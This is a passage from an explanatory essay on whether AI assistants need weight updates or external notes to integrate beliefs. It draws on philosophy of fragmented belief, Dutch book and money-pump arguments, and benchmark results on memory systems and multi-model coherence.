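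Even so, BeliefMem did well in tests. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, it succeeded 59.9% of the time using half of the available stored experience. The next best method, ReadAgent, reached 54.0%, and a model without memory reached 22.4%. On LoCoMo, which tests question answering about long conversations, BeliefMem averaged an F1 of 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with a published 41.0 for the memory system Mem0. When Liao and colleagues kept only the likeliest conclusion for each subject, success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the probabilities, it fell only to 51.8%, so having the alternatives available seems to account for most of the benefit. The drop to 28.7% probably exaggerates the harm of storing single conclusions, since ReadAgent did much better without BeliefMem's probabilities.

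BeliefMem helps an agent revise one belief, but it doesn't update related ones. For example, a factory's location and the usual delivery time are separate entries, so new evidence about the location doesn't change the delivery time. The model has to infer the connection when it reads both entries.

### Reading, correcting and deleting a belief

External memory also has practical advantages that don't depend on benchmark scores. The owner in Hamburg can open the note about Izmir, check when the assistant wrote it, and correct it. Rajesh and colleagues point out that weights offer no built-in way to trace a fact to its source or withdraw only that fact. BeliefMem keeps earlier versions with their dates, so it can still answer questions about where the factory was last year.

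A company can also give many agents the same store, so that one correction is available to all of them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes shared stores with different access rights for different agents and a log of changes. According to i-SCOOP, permanently deleting a store also deletes all its memories and their earlier versions. These controls would help with the danger that Herd describes, because a reviewer could find and remove a note redefining "people". If a model had learned the same belief through training, it would contain no such sentence to remove.

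However, deleting a note does not remove copies of a fact that dreaming has already put in a wiki or a second store. Someone reading a note can also see only what the assistant could have used, not whether it used it.

### Improving notes without gradient descent

Someone who thinks integration needs weight updates can object that rewriting notes has no equivalent of gradient descent. The gradient shows which way to move each weight, but nobody can calculate a gradient for a sentence in a note. If an assistant plans a trip to the wrong city, the failure alone doesn't show which note to change, or how.

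Ai agrees that this is a central difficulty. Most updates to an agent's memory change text and how it is organised, not parameters, and any one of a long series of decisions about what to write, keep, retrieve and use may cause a task to fail. It can also be unclear how widely a lesson applies. When a user rejects an itinerary, the reason may concern that trip, that user or travellers in general.

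But an agent's memory allows experiments that would be hard to do with a person. A developer can run the same model on the same task with different notes and compare the results. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, build a system called BEAM on this idea. After the model has attempted a task with several retrieved memories, BEAM repeats the attempt with each memory left out in turn:

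contribution of a memory = result with all memories − result without that one

A memory gets credit if the model succeeds with it and fails without it. BEAM uses these results to train a small estimator that predicts which memories will help with which tasks, while the main model stays fixed. Across five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, BEAM beat the best alternative by an average of 3.93 percentage points with one model and 2.43 with another.

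This only partly answers the objection. BEAM needs an extra run for every memory it tests, while a single backward pass through a network gives the gradient for billions of weights. The estimator is a LoRA adapter trained by gradient descent, so BEAM still relies on weight updates to learn which notes to choose. BEAM also doesn't improve the wording of existing notes.

Trial and error can improve how notes are written if there is a good test. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents wrote facts about contracts to a shared file and overwrote each other's work, so that only 41 of 57 facts survived. A dreaming process then reviewed the failures, proposed new instructions and rebuilt the notes. With one page per contract and exact quotations of the terms, all 57 facts survived. Missing facts are easy to count, but it is much harder to detect that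 a fact failed to influence a travel budget, because someone has to think of checking the budget. Gradient descent doesn't remove that problem, since the loss covers only the text the developer chose for training.

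## The view that beliefs can stay fragmented

Advocates of weight updates and advocates of notes disagree about where to keep a belief, but both want the system to use it wherever it is relevant. Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent with limited time and memory has to meet this standard. They think its beliefs can stay in fragments, each available in some situations and not in others. David Lewis proposed this idea about people's beliefs in 1982, and Robert Stalnaker developed it in *Inquiry* (1984).

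### Two maps of one town

In Lewis's example, Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis didn't believe that the town had an impossible shape.

Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how such a person might behave. On Nassau Street, he points across the street when someone asks which way north is. On the train, he points along the track. To get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving. Each action fits a different, internally consistent picture of Princeton.

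Philosophers often compare a person's beliefs to a map that the person steers by. Egan prefers to compare them to an atlas, in which the person uses one page on the street and another on the train. Egan thinks the simpler alternative, a single map that contains contradictions, would predict the wrong behavior. Someone with such a map would be confused everywhere or choose directions at random, but the person in the example walks confidently in both places.

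Lewis eventually put the two pictures together, saw the conflict, and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

### Having information without having access to it

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, distinguishes two failures that look alike from outside. A person may lack a piece of information, or may have it but be unable to access it in the form the task requires.

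Schwarz's first example is an explanation he gave his ten-year-old daughter of why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits a and b equals

10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b. She already knew every fact in this explanation but hadn't put them together. In the second example, a weak chess player makes a move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. He knew where each piece could go, so an explanation of his mistake would contain no facts that were new to him.

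An assistant whose search misses the note about Izmir is in a similar position.

### Access tables

In the early 1980s, before anyone could search for telephone numbers online, hackers prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, point out that the two kinds of book contain the same information. But a hacker could find the name for a number at once in the reverse book, and would have had to search hundreds of pages of the ordinary one.

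Human memory can also work in only one direction. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't recall her name. Neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no" accurately describes whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because "yes" would imply that he can answer both questions and "no" would imply that he can answer neither.

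Elga and Rayo instead describe Jack with an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available to him there. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) calls these situations choice conditions and gives each one its own credence function, a coherent assignment of probabilities. The probabilities in the table below are illustrative. The last row adds a case of recognition, like Egan's example of a woman who can't recall the name of the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone suggests Gretl.

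| Choice condition | Probability that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H | What Jack does |
|---|---|---|
| He hears the name and needs the apartment | 0.98 | Answers "23-H" |
| He sees the apartment number and needs the name | 0.01 | Gives no answer |
| Someone asks whether Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H | 0.98 | Answers "yes" |

Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, so the 0.01 doesn't mean that Jack thinks she lives somewhere else. We can credit Jack with a set of beliefs if someone who had them would behave much as his table predicts. This is close to the behavioral definition of belief used above for AI systems, and both allow for partial cases.

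Stalnaker had suggested that all of a person's actions can be rational if each follows from some coherent picture of the world, even if no one picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo turn this into a rule. In choice condition c, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility according to that row's credence function P_c:

expected utility of an action = Σ P_c(state) × utility of the action in that state

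Suppose Jack is at the door of 23-H and can say either "Hello, Beatrice!" or just "Hello!". Getting the name right is worth 5 to him, getting it wrong −10, and a plain greeting 0. With the probability in the second row, using the name has an expected utility of 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.85, so he should leave it out. With the probability in the first row, it would be 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 10 = 4.7, so he should use it. In principle, someone could exploit the difference between the rows with bets that guarantee Jack a loss (a Dutch book), but under this rule he evaluates each choice using only its own row. For an agent whose table has a single row, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility maximisation.

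A table with enough rows could fit any behavior, but it would then list what someone does without explaining it. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows fine enough to capture most of what the person does and coarse enough to give a systematic description. They make no claim about the mechanism behind the rows, so two creatures with completely different brains could have the same table.

### Obvious logic without all of logic

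The model is mainly meant to solve a problem in decision theory. Standard Bayesian theory requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, which makes the agent logically omniscient. Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note. But according to the standard theory, he is already certain of the answer, so looking isn't worth even the slight effort.

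Dropping the requirement altogether would allow too much. Nobody who understands the word "and" should think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". It seems natural to require people to respect the obvious steps of logic and excuse them from the rest, but a single credence function q can't do this. If each sentence in a long proof obviously follows from the one before, then respecting every step means that

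q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that the last sentence follows from the first.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading the obvious steps over many rows. They require only local coherence, which applies to the sentences that the agent is attending to in a given condition. If A and B are two such sentences, then

- P_c(not A) = 1 − P_c(A)
- P_c(A or B) = P_c(A) + P_c(B) − P_c(A and B)
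- P_c(A and B) is no greater than P_c(A) or P_c(B)

and a trivially true sentence has a probability of 1. Gottlob Frege, for example, understood the logical system he had invented, but didn't see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it. On this model, the obvious consequences of Frege's axioms were each available to him in some condition, but the crucial one only when he had Russell's example in mind.

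Each row's credence function is fully coherent about how the world might be, but a row can still contain errors about logic because the possibilities include worlds in which words such as "and" work differently. When Watson doubts a complicated logical truth, he is unsure whether that string of symbols expresses a truth.

Even local coherence is demanding. A poker player wondering whether the next card will be an ace or a heart has to give "ace or heart" a probability of 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. Many sensible players wouldn't get that figure, and Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic version would need a looser standard of what is obvious.

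### Deciding what to think about next

Moriarty then has an associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The symbols &, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is a contradiction, but few people would see that immediately. Watson works through it in parts, noticing that "(S & ¬W) ∨ S" is true exactly when S is, and "(S & W) ∨ W" is true exactly when W is. So the whole sentence is true only if it is sunny and windy but not both.

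In the model, each step of Watson's thinking makes a few sentences salient. The logical information about those sentences then becomes available in every row of his table, so his beliefs become more unified as he thinks. Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to attend to as an action like any other, so the same expected utility rule determines whether he should start thinking and when he should stop.

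Suppose he initially gives the sentence a probability of 0.2, and expects that some effort, which he values at £1, would settle the question. Then

- betting at once is worth 0.2 × £95 − 0.8 × £5 = £15
- thinking first, and betting only if the sentence turns out to be true, is worth 0.2 × £95 − £1 = £18

Watson should think before he bets, unless the effort would cost him more than £4. In that case he should bet without thinking, although he would lose. This is why, under the model, it is often best to unify beliefs further but not completely. Connecting two beliefs is worthwhile when the expected improvement in later choices is worth more than the effort, and for most pairs of beliefs it isn't. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo admit that they have no full answer to the regress this could create.

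Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) raises two further problems. First, real people don't manage to spread each logical insight to every row. Egan suggests a graded standard, on which an agent does better the more widely an update spreads. This standard is very close to belief integration. Second, the rule judges a choice by the information the agent used, not by the information the agent should have used. A parent who doesn't think of their promise to collect the children from school may maximise expected utility by staying at work, but has still made a mistake. So has an assistant that plans the travel budget sensibly from everything except the note about Izmir.

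### The cost of checking every belief

The case for tolerating fragmented beliefs also draws on how memory works. The central claim of *Rationality and the structure of human memory* (Cherniak, 1983) is that we can't judge whether someone acts rationally without a theory of that person's memory and the trade-offs in managing it. People have a large, mostly inactive long-term memory and a small short-term memory in which they do most of their reasoning. They are likely to notice a contradiction between two beliefs only if both are in short-term memory at once. A small short-term memory makes searching and checking fast, but the search has to rely on rules of thumb that bring up different things in different circumstances.

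A thorough check would take far too long. The simplest way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is a truth table, which has one row for every combination of true and false. For n independent propositions it has 2ⁿ rows. The best-known illustration, from Cherniak's later book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), uses only 138 propositions, which give

2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows

People have many more than 138 beliefs, but even 138 logically independent beliefs would be too many to check for consistency with a truth table. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

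The figure somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because better methods than a truth table can often solve much larger problems quickly. These methods can still be too slow on hard cases, and nobody could run one on all of a person's beliefs before every decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human belief. Others could reply that an ideal nobody can reach may still be useful for judging which of two imperfect agents is doing better. The argument applies only to contradictions that are hard to find, not to those the agent has already noticed.

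### When a fragmented mind does better

Cherniak's argument implies that fragmentation is a drawback worth accepting. Egan argues further that it can sometimes be an advantage, even for an agent with the resources to unify its beliefs.

One reason to keep beliefs fragmented is that some of them may come from an unreliable source. Keeping those apart from the rest prevents them from spreading through inference and limits how much behavior they misdirect. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, an agent that believes the opposite in every situation is worse off than one that believes the claim in some situations and suspends judgment in others. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that might have stored a false note or learned something false.

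Fragmentation can also be useful because most information is irrelevant most of the time. A driver in Baltimore needs to know Baltimore's streets and gains nothing from recalling New Brunswick's. Since attention is limited, it is better to have each city's streets available only in that city. But the information has to be available where it is needed, and a driver who could recall each city's streets only while in the other city would be badly off. Egan leaves open whether that would be a failure of rationality or of some other kind.

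Egan also describes a plain failure of reasoning. During a thunderstorm, the power went out and the television went dark, so a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer, despite knowing that it needed electricity. The friend had updated some beliefs in light of the power cut but not others. Something similar happens when people are corrected and give up a belief but keep conclusions they had drawn from it. Egan thinks that any good model of fragmented belief has to describe which evidence affects which fragment, and that philosophers have barely begun to say when such uneven updating is rational.

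### Too much logic within each fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that fragmentation only moves the problem of logical omniscience into the individual fragments. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so it contains everything that follows from its contents. Suppose that in one fragment an agent knows that "it rains" is true, that "if it rains, the match is off" is true, and that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, so is "B". Then the agent also knows in that fragment that "the match is off" is true. The same reasoning applies to each further step, so a first-year logic student who knows a few axioms and this one rule would know every theorem that follows from them, including those with proofs thousands of steps long.

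Bjerring and Tang consider several ways out.

- **Smaller fragments.** Perhaps no single fragment contains both the premises and the rule. But then the agent could miss even the simplest inferences, and Elga and Rayo want their agents to be logically competent.
- **Rules without instances.** A student might know a rule in general and not recognise a particular case of it. But it is hard to see why this would happen to someone who fully understands the sentences involved.
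- **Attention.** Elga and Rayo could say that the conclusion isn't salient, so local coherence doesn't apply to it. But if an agent is attending to A, to B and to "A and B", it seems arbitrary to say that "B and (A and B)" is out of view.

A defender might also say that the agent has access to the distant conclusion in one condition but not in others, like Jack with his neighbour's name. Andrea Onofri rejects this reply in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2025) because an agent with access to the conclusion in some condition would be able to state it there. A student who can't find a proof may not be able to say with confidence that the theorem is true under any condition.

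Schwarz raises a related difficulty. People can typically combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. A boundary between fragments would explain why someone can't combine facts on opposite sides of it, but not why the number of facts matters.

### Limits on processing

Onofri instead explains such failures by how a system processes what it represents. Onofri imagines a machine that takes in two logical formulas and tries to turn the first into the second by applying a rule of inference. If it succeeds within a fixed time, it reports that the second follows from the first. Otherwise it stops. The machine might confirm that B follows from A and that C follows from B, but run out of time on A and C. It has a single set of rules and no fragments, but it can take only a limited number of steps. This explanation also fits Schwarz's observation, since combining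 eight facts usually takes more steps than combining two.

Onofri applies the same idea to Lewis. The fragment that guided Lewis on Nassau Street included the beliefs that the street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it. Together these imply that the railway didn't run north–south, but Lewis might never have said so or acted on it. This isn't puzzling if drawing the conclusion took effort that Lewis hadn't made.

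This account is still only an outline. Onofri acknowledges that it lacks a general link between access and belief, and that explaining real failures would require evidence about how human minds process information. The account also keeps part of the view it opposes, because Onofri defines access relative to a condition and a type of behavior, much as an access table does. Stalnaker accepted that limits on computation explain some failures without any fragments. The objections are therefore strongest against the assumption that each fragment is perfectly coherent, and much weaker against the claim that an agent can have information in one situation and be unable to use it in another.

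### Choice conditions and retrieval

An external memory gives an AI system something like an access table. The current request is the choice condition, and the few highest-scoring notes are the information available in it. But each row of an access table is coherent by definition, while the retrieved notes may contradict each other. The weights also contribute to every answer, whichever notes are retrieved. And when Watson works something out, the result becomes available in every row of his table, whereas a model with fixed weights has to save the result in a note and retrieve it later.

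## Whether coherence is demanded of decisions or of stored beliefs

An agent whose credences change from one situation to the next can lose money on bets that each look fair at the time, as Jack could with his two answers about apartment 23-H. Such losses are the usual reason for requiring coherence. If they are the only reason, the requirement applies to an agent's choices, and an assistant could meet it with notes, weights or both.

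### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss whatever happens. The argument from Dutch books goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives its starting assumptions:

- An agent with credence p in a claim should pay p × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.
- An agent that should pay x for one bet and y for another should pay x + y for the two together. Philosophers call this the Package Principle.

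If an agent's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss, and if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that both assumptions can fail. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. An agent can also decline to bet. The theorem therefore shows that incoherent prices expose an agent to a certain kind of loss, but not that the loss will occur.

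### One order, two bets

Suppose the assistant in Hamburg can buy bets on deliveries. In context A, while planning assembly work, it retrieves an old note that the pump housings always arrive on time. Its credence that the next order will arrive by Friday is 0.7, so it pays $0.70 for a bet that pays $1 if the order does. In context B, while preparing customs forms, it retrieves the note about Izmir. Its credence that the order will arrive by Friday is now 0.4, so it pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if the order does not.

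| | Order arrives by Friday | Order does not arrive by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the bet from context A | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Profit on the bet from context B | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

The assistant pays $1.30 and receives $1. Its credences are coherent within each context (0.7 and 0.3 in A, 0.4 and 0.6 in B), and the sure loss equals the difference between them:

0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

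The same difference would also guarantee the assistant a gain of $0.30 if someone bought both bets from it at these prices. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book".

### When the loss shows a fault

An agent can lose in exactly this way because it has learned something. Suppose that on Monday its credence in arrival is 0.7 and it expects news from customs on Wednesday. There is a 40% chance of bad news, which would lower the credence to 0.4, and a 60% chance of good news, which would raise it to 0.9. These possibilities average out to its present credence:

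0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70

Nobody can plan on Monday to profit from this agent. After bad news, it will pay $0.60 for the second bet and lose $0.30 overall. After good news, it will pay only $0.10, so the two bets cost $0.80 and it gains $0.20. Its average result is zero. A counterparty who declines to sell the second bet after good news still loses $0.20 on average, because the bet it sold for $0.70 is now worth $0.90.

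The change in the assistant's credence is different because someone can foresee it. The notes stay the same between the two contexts, so a counterparty who has learned which questions retrieve which note can plan both sales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen gives a similar condition for bets made over time, which is that a bettor can guarantee a profit only against an agent already committed to a particular faulty way of updating. A fixed set of notes with a fixed search rule comes close to such a commitment.

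Even a foreseeable change in credence isn't always irrational. In an example by William Talbott, a woman ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten, her credence will be 0.1. A bookmaker could sell her a bet on last night's dinner for $0.99 and buy it back a year later for $0.10. But she would be wrong to lower her credence now just because she expects to forget. An assistant that fails to retrieve a note is in a similar position, except that the note still exists and a better search could find it.

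The loss also depends on who deals with the assistant. Someone who deals with it only in context A makes an ordinary bet, which they might win or lose. Even without a counterparty, the assistant might waste money by booking fitters for Friday in one session and ordering emergency parts in another. That alone wouldn't prove incoherence, since an agent with a steady credence of 0.55 might sensibly do both as a precaution.

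Finally, the assistant in context B has no record of its first bet. If the software added a ledger of open commitments to every context, the assistant would see that the second bet would lock in a loss of $0.30, and a rule against completing a set of bets that guarantees a loss would stop it from placing that bet.

The ledger does need that rule. In context B, the $0.70 is already gone, and the first bet is worth $0.40 by the assistant's current credence. Paying $0.60 to turn that bet into a certain $1 would also net $0.40. An assistant that looks only at future gains would therefore be indifferent at $0.60 and would buy at $0.59.

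Refusing also doesn't correct any mistake the assistant made in context A. If the two notes together justify a credence of 0.5, the first bet still loses $0.20 on average. A ledger can prevent the guaranteed loss even if the assistant hasn't integrated the belief. The ledger would help more if the old price of $0.70 prompted the assistant to look for the information behind it.

### Money pumps and memory

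The money pump is the corresponding argument about preferences. Suppose the assistant prefers carrier A to B for speed, B to C for price, and C to A for reliability, perhaps because each comparison retrieves a different note. Each change of carrier costs €20. If the assistant starts with A and switches to C, then to B, then back to A, it has spent €60 and has the same carrier as before.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know in advance which choices it will face, so that ignorance can't explain the loss. This foresight may not protect the agent, since Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a pump that works against an agent that reasons backwards from the last choice.

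Memory is a more promising defence. The essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that an agent could inspect the whole sequence, choose an acceptable end point and stick to that plan. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, not on options it has already passed up.

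Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) develops this defence into a wider objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't concern losses. The Dutch book theorem concerns losses but constrains only credences.

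The objection is to the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, they have a "preferential gap" rather than indifference.

An agent with this gap could swap an egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without ever acting against a preference. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent can then take the album, but won't swap it for the egg alone.

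A reader noted that this policy would go wrong after an unlucky gamble, when the best remaining option may be worse than one the agent turned down. Thornley therefore limited it to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned that option down. The revised policy handles the two bets correctly, because an assistant that could have kept its initial $1.30 won't finish with a certain $1 unless it has learned something like the news from customs.

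Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of coherence arguments, replied that an agent with no preference between two goods shouldn't object to swapping them in whichever direction completes the money pump. The policy gives the agent a reason to object, but Gustafsson doubts that it is a good one. When the agent chooses between the album and the egg alone, the egg with a dollar is no longer available, and nothing still on offer is better than the egg alone. He thinks an unavailable option shouldn't affect the choice, however well the agent remembers it.

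Gustafsson's reply concerns whether the policy is rational. Whether an AI system will lose money depends more on whether it follows the policy, and a developer could build one that does. Thornley is less confident about another axiom, transitivity, under which an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Thornley accepts that a money pump against some violations of transitivity seems to work when the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, and real AI systems often won't know.

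### Different stores, same choices

In the discussion below the essay, Charlie Steiner observed that an agent with preferential gaps and a memory of its past choices will look from the outside as if it has complete preferences. Another reader added that decision theory treats an agent as a black box. Thornley replied that we must at least specify what the preferences are about. Someone who keeps paying to change ice cream flavours is wasting money if they care only about the flavour, but not if they enjoy the sequence of trades. Thornley still agrees that we can check for gaps and for the policy by watching only what an agent does.

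The same reasoning applies to credences. An assistant that learned about both the supplier's record and the move through training might give a credence of 0.55 in every context. Another might keep the information in two notes, always retrieve both, and also arrive at 0.55. Any set of bets that exploited one would also exploit the other. But a third assistant, with no external memory, might have learned to expect punctual deliveries when reading assembly plans and late ones when reading customs forms. It would lose $0.30 in the same way as the assistant that retrieved one note at a time.

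Some philosophers think the monetary loss only illustrates a deeper fault. Brad Armendt calls it "divided-mind" inconsistency, because the agent values the same option in two ways. Ramsey similarly objected that such a person's choice would depend on how the options were presented, which aptly describes an assistant whose credence depends on the wording of a request. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this version of the argument still has to link credences to how an agent evaluates options. The inconsistency is in those evaluations, whether they come from notes or weights.

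Coherence doesn't guarantee belief integration, however. No Dutch book will catch an assistant that ignores the news and assumes Rotterdam in every session.

### The cost of checking

Someone who favours weight updates can accept all this and argue from cost. With 1,000 open commitments, there are

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs that might conflict, and each new commitment requires 1,000 further comparisons. Checking pairs isn't enough either. Suppose only one of three carriers can win a contract, and three sessions each give a different carrier a probability of 0.4. Any two of these add up to 0.8, which is possible, but all three add up to 1.2. Checking every group of commitments soon becomes impossible, much as Cherniak argued for human beliefs.

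A model whose weights held a single integrated estimate could skip most of this. If a weight update cost €50 and each check cost €0.01, the update would be cheaper after 5,000 decisions, if it worked and the fact stayed true that long. One of Thornley's readers makes the related point that a policy of remembering rejected options uses memory that might be more valuable for something else. Another points out that complete preferences also take a lot of work, because the agent has to compare every possible pair of options.

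This may make weight updates more economical, depending on the prices of training, search and computation and on how often a fact matters, but it doesn't make them logically necessary.

### Exploitation and training

People often use coherence arguments to predict how AI systems will develop. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes them as a force acting on agents, but allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose. Two different pressures could produce this force.

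Exploitation pressure comes from counterparties who find and profit from swings in an agent's credences. The losses change the agent only if someone responds to them, so a deployed assistant with fixed weights will repeat the mistake until its developer changes its software, notes or training. Readers of Thornley's essay disagree about how strong this pressure will be. One treats resistance to money pumps as a security requirement in a hostile environment, while another doubts that AI systems will face anything like the selection that made humans partly coherent.

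Training pressure needs no hostile counterparty. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on many similar orders, of which a fraction f arrive on time, and rewards it for the profit on each bet separately. The average profits are then

context A: f − 0.70  
context B: (1 − f) − 0.60

and they add up to −0.30 whatever f is. At least one of the bets must lose money on average, so training has a reason to change its price. If it succeeds, the prices will approach f and 1 − f, which are coherent, even though no part of the reward compares the two contexts. Coherence would be a by-product of accuracy.

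This works only for situations that training repeats often enough, so it wouldn't correct a swing caused by a note the assistant wrote last week. Ordinary training on text also exerts no such pressure when different types of document consistently disagree.

### Tasks and minds

A similar disagreement concerns goals. Sceptics doubt that making AI systems more capable will also make them more coherent, meaning that they pursue one consistent set of aims. People become more capable by earning money, taking courses or making powerful friends, but they become more coherent by reflecting on what they want, which can take a lifetime and may compete with getting things done. A system trained on highly varied material could likewise remain a collection of inconsistent habits triggered by different contexts.

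The main reply is that tasks require coherence, regardless of what kind of mind performs them. A system working on a long project across many fields has to direct all its actions towards the same result, or it will keep undoing its own work. Some proponents add that a mind with any long-term aims will gradually bring its other habits under control. Sceptics can accept the point about tasks but reject this addition, since the environment may reward short-term habits just as much.

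If the need for coherence comes from tasks, then the whole process that carries out a task has to be coherent. For an assistant, that process includes the model, the notes, the search, the ledger and any software that checks its answers. Moving the pump housing supply chain to Izmir would require the delivery, customs and insurance plans to fit together, but the model would not need to hold the whole plan in its weights.

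### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), a paper for workshops at the machine learning conference ICML, measures the incoherence that can arise when different parts of a system answer different parts of a question. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock market debut of a US AI startup in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.5.

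The measure is the distance from the combined answer x to the nearest coherent answer Π(x):

ε = ‖x − Π(x)‖

When exactly one of m outcomes must happen, this is usually the excess or shortfall in the total divided by √m. For the four sectors it is 1.5/2 = 0.75. For the two bets on the Hamburg order, priced at 0.70 and 0.60, it is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21, and the nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45.

The main experiment used four mid-sized models and 1,876 combinations of their answers to logically related questions. A program first adjusted each model's answers to a set of questions to make them coherent. Each combination then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model, so any incoherence came from combining the answers. Combined answers were incoherent in 94% of cases where exactly one outcome had to happen, 66% where one question was the negation of the other, 43% for "or"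 questions and 33% for "and" questions.

Kotawala also proves that when each question goes to a single component, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical constraint links questions assigned to different components. Averaging complete forecasts from every component would avoid the problem, but every component would then have to answer every question.

Stronger models reduced the incoherence. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (with its reasoning switched off), the average distance on sets of exclusive outcomes fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the combined answers were still incoherent.

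A control experiment more closely resembles one assistant in several sessions. It replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 22% and 60% of the original distance remained, depending on the type of question. These runs had no stored memories. Giving each run a different note would probably increase the disagreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

Kotawala then tried several remedies on sets of exclusive outcomes:

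| Remedy | Sets tested | Average distance | Sets with a distance above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each model web search results | 30 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the full set of outcomes | 30 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Ask another model to reconcile the answers | 100 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Calculate the nearest coherent answer | 100 | 0 | 0% |

On the 30 sets used to test web search, the average without it was 0.260, so searching made the results slightly worse. Giving each part more information doesn't help if no part has information about how its answer relates to the others. Asking another model to reconcile the answers worked much better, but increased the distance in 7 of 100 sets.

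Kotawala acknowledges that the calculation had an unfair advantage, because the program received the logical constraints explicitly while the models had to infer them from text. In ordinary office work, nobody supplies a formula connecting a factory's address with next year's travel budget. The calculation also makes the probabilities consistent with one another, but not necessarily accurate.

In a further test, a strong reasoning model could consult the other models repeatedly before submitting an answer. It gave no incoherent answers in 200 attempts, but needed about 6.7 calls per question, compared with one for the calculation. With enough checking, a system with fixed weights can therefore give coherent answers, at least on questions with a clear structure, but it needs more computation to do so.

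The benefit of making probabilities coherent also depended on how the final betting decision was made. Kotawala used the combined probabilities to bet on 1,252 sets of questions, each set having exactly one winning outcome. When the betting rule divided the money in proportion to the probabilities, making them coherent first raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.168, equivalent to a payoff about 18% higher. With betting rules that already corrected for incoherence, the improvement was only 0.006.

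## How consistency across contexts is measured

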